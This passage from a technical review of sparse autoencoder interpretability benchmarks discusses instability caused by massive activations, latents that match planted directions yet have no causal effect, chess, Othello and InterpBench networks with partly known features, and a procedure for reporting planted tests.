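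An L1 penalty favours the single latent because the pair's activations have a larger sum. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, after which 73% to 99.5% of the top latents reappeared in the affected models. But across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations are only one cause of instability.

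The most variable planted feature in SynthSAEBench accounts for less than 1% of the variance, while a single direction in GPT-2 accounts for 97%. To reproduce this in the benchmark, an experimenter could add a feature that fires on 1% of inputs with a strength of about 1,600. The other features typically have strengths of 4 or 5.

### Recovered directions without a causal effect

A dictionary vector can match a planted direction while its latent does nothing when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, tests for this in a tiny network trained to compress 32 sparse features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and matched each feature to the closest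 dictionary vector. For each match, Bal gave the network inputs containing only that feature, switched off the matching latent, and measured how the network's output changed.

The headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features had no causal effect, overstates the result. It comes from 17 of 22 best matches in a deliberately poor SAE, which used 13 active latents instead of four. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a cosine similarity above the paper's own threshold of 0.90. SAEs with these settings recovered about 11% of the features on average, no better than 128 random latents would do in eight dimensions.

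Bal later retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure. The poor SAE then had 18 matches above the threshold, three of which never fired for their feature. The good SAE had 22, and two of them never fired, despite cosine similarities above 0.999.

The two failures in the good SAE came from pairs of features that the network had placed in opposite directions. Each pair shared one latent, which fired for only one of the two features, but the unsigned score counted both as found. A signed score would have revealed the error without a causal test. Forcing the latent to a negative value produced the other feature, so its vector was useful for changing the network's output even though the latent could not detect that feature.

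Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts matched a latent above the threshold, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common this problem is. Opposite pairs still give a clear example of a failure that SynthSAEBench cannot produce, because its directions are nearly perpendicular.

### Trained networks with partly known features

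Ready-made planted activations do not feed into any later layers, so an experimenter cannot test whether a recovered feature affects a network's behaviour. One alternative is to train a network on a task whose important facts are known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al., 2024) used networks trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. For any move, a program can calculate thousands of facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on F3.

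The SAEs were scored on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the average F1 score of the latents that best detect each fact. Board reconstruction measures how well the latents that detect some fact very precisely can together reproduce the whole board. SAEs did worse than linear probes on both, as they do on SynthSAEBench. Here the network learns its features' directions and strengths in training, so nobody has to guess how much the features should overlap.

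The list of true features is still an assumption. We can tell from a chess game whether there is a knight on F3, but not whether the network represents this with one direction. Researchers studying a network trained on Othello first looked for black and white pieces in its activations, and needed nonlinear probes to find them. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes work if they are trained to detect the current player's pieces and the opponent's instead. An SAE that had learned the network's own features would have scored badly against a list of black and white pieces.

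The list is also incomplete, so an experimenter cannot assign the whole residual to its sources, but they can train a probe for "knight on F3" on the residual alone. If the probe succeeds, the SAE has left some information about the knight unexplained, either because it missed the feature or because it got the feature's direction or strength wrong. Comparing the probe's direction with the dictionary vectors would help tell which of these happened.

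InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, provides small transformers that implement known algorithms. Its training method swaps an internal activation between two inputs and trains the network so that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. It also penalizes effects on the output from parts of the network outside the intended circuit. The experimenter therefore knows which component should carry which variable, and can test this causally. However, the training does not determine which direction within a component represents the variable, or what else the component represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench is not directly applicable to SAEs because it was built for finding circuits.

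Bal's small network lies between these approaches and fully planted data. The experimenter chooses the features and their firings, but training determines the directions, which can be read exactly from the weights. The network's weakness is that all its features come from the input, so it computes none of them itself.

### Reporting a planted test

A report on a planted test should let readers judge how far the result depends on the data. A workable procedure is as follows:

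1. List every assumption with its value, including the number of features and dimensions, firing rates, correlations, strengths, noise and the source of the directions. Where possible, give the same measurement for the real network. Explained variance, $\gamma$ and the share of variance along the top direction need no true features.
2. Vary one assumption at a time, far enough to include the real network's value. For the directions, compare random vectors with vectors from a trained SAE or with neurons' output vectors, and include some opposite pairs.
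3. Run the whole method on a null dataset with the same mean and covariance, and score a random dictionary on the planted data. Print both results next to the main ones.
4. Repeat the test with several seeds, and report signed, one-to-one matches together with F1.
5. Test the method on a trained network with partly known features, and check there that changing a recovered latent has the expected effect.
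6. For each conclusion, state the settings under which it held and those under which it failed.

The last step often narrows a claim considerably. For example, whether Matryoshka SAEs recover features best depends on the training settings and scores used, so that claim should always specify them. The conclusion that explained variance is a poor guide to feature recovery does hold across several datasets and types of SAE.
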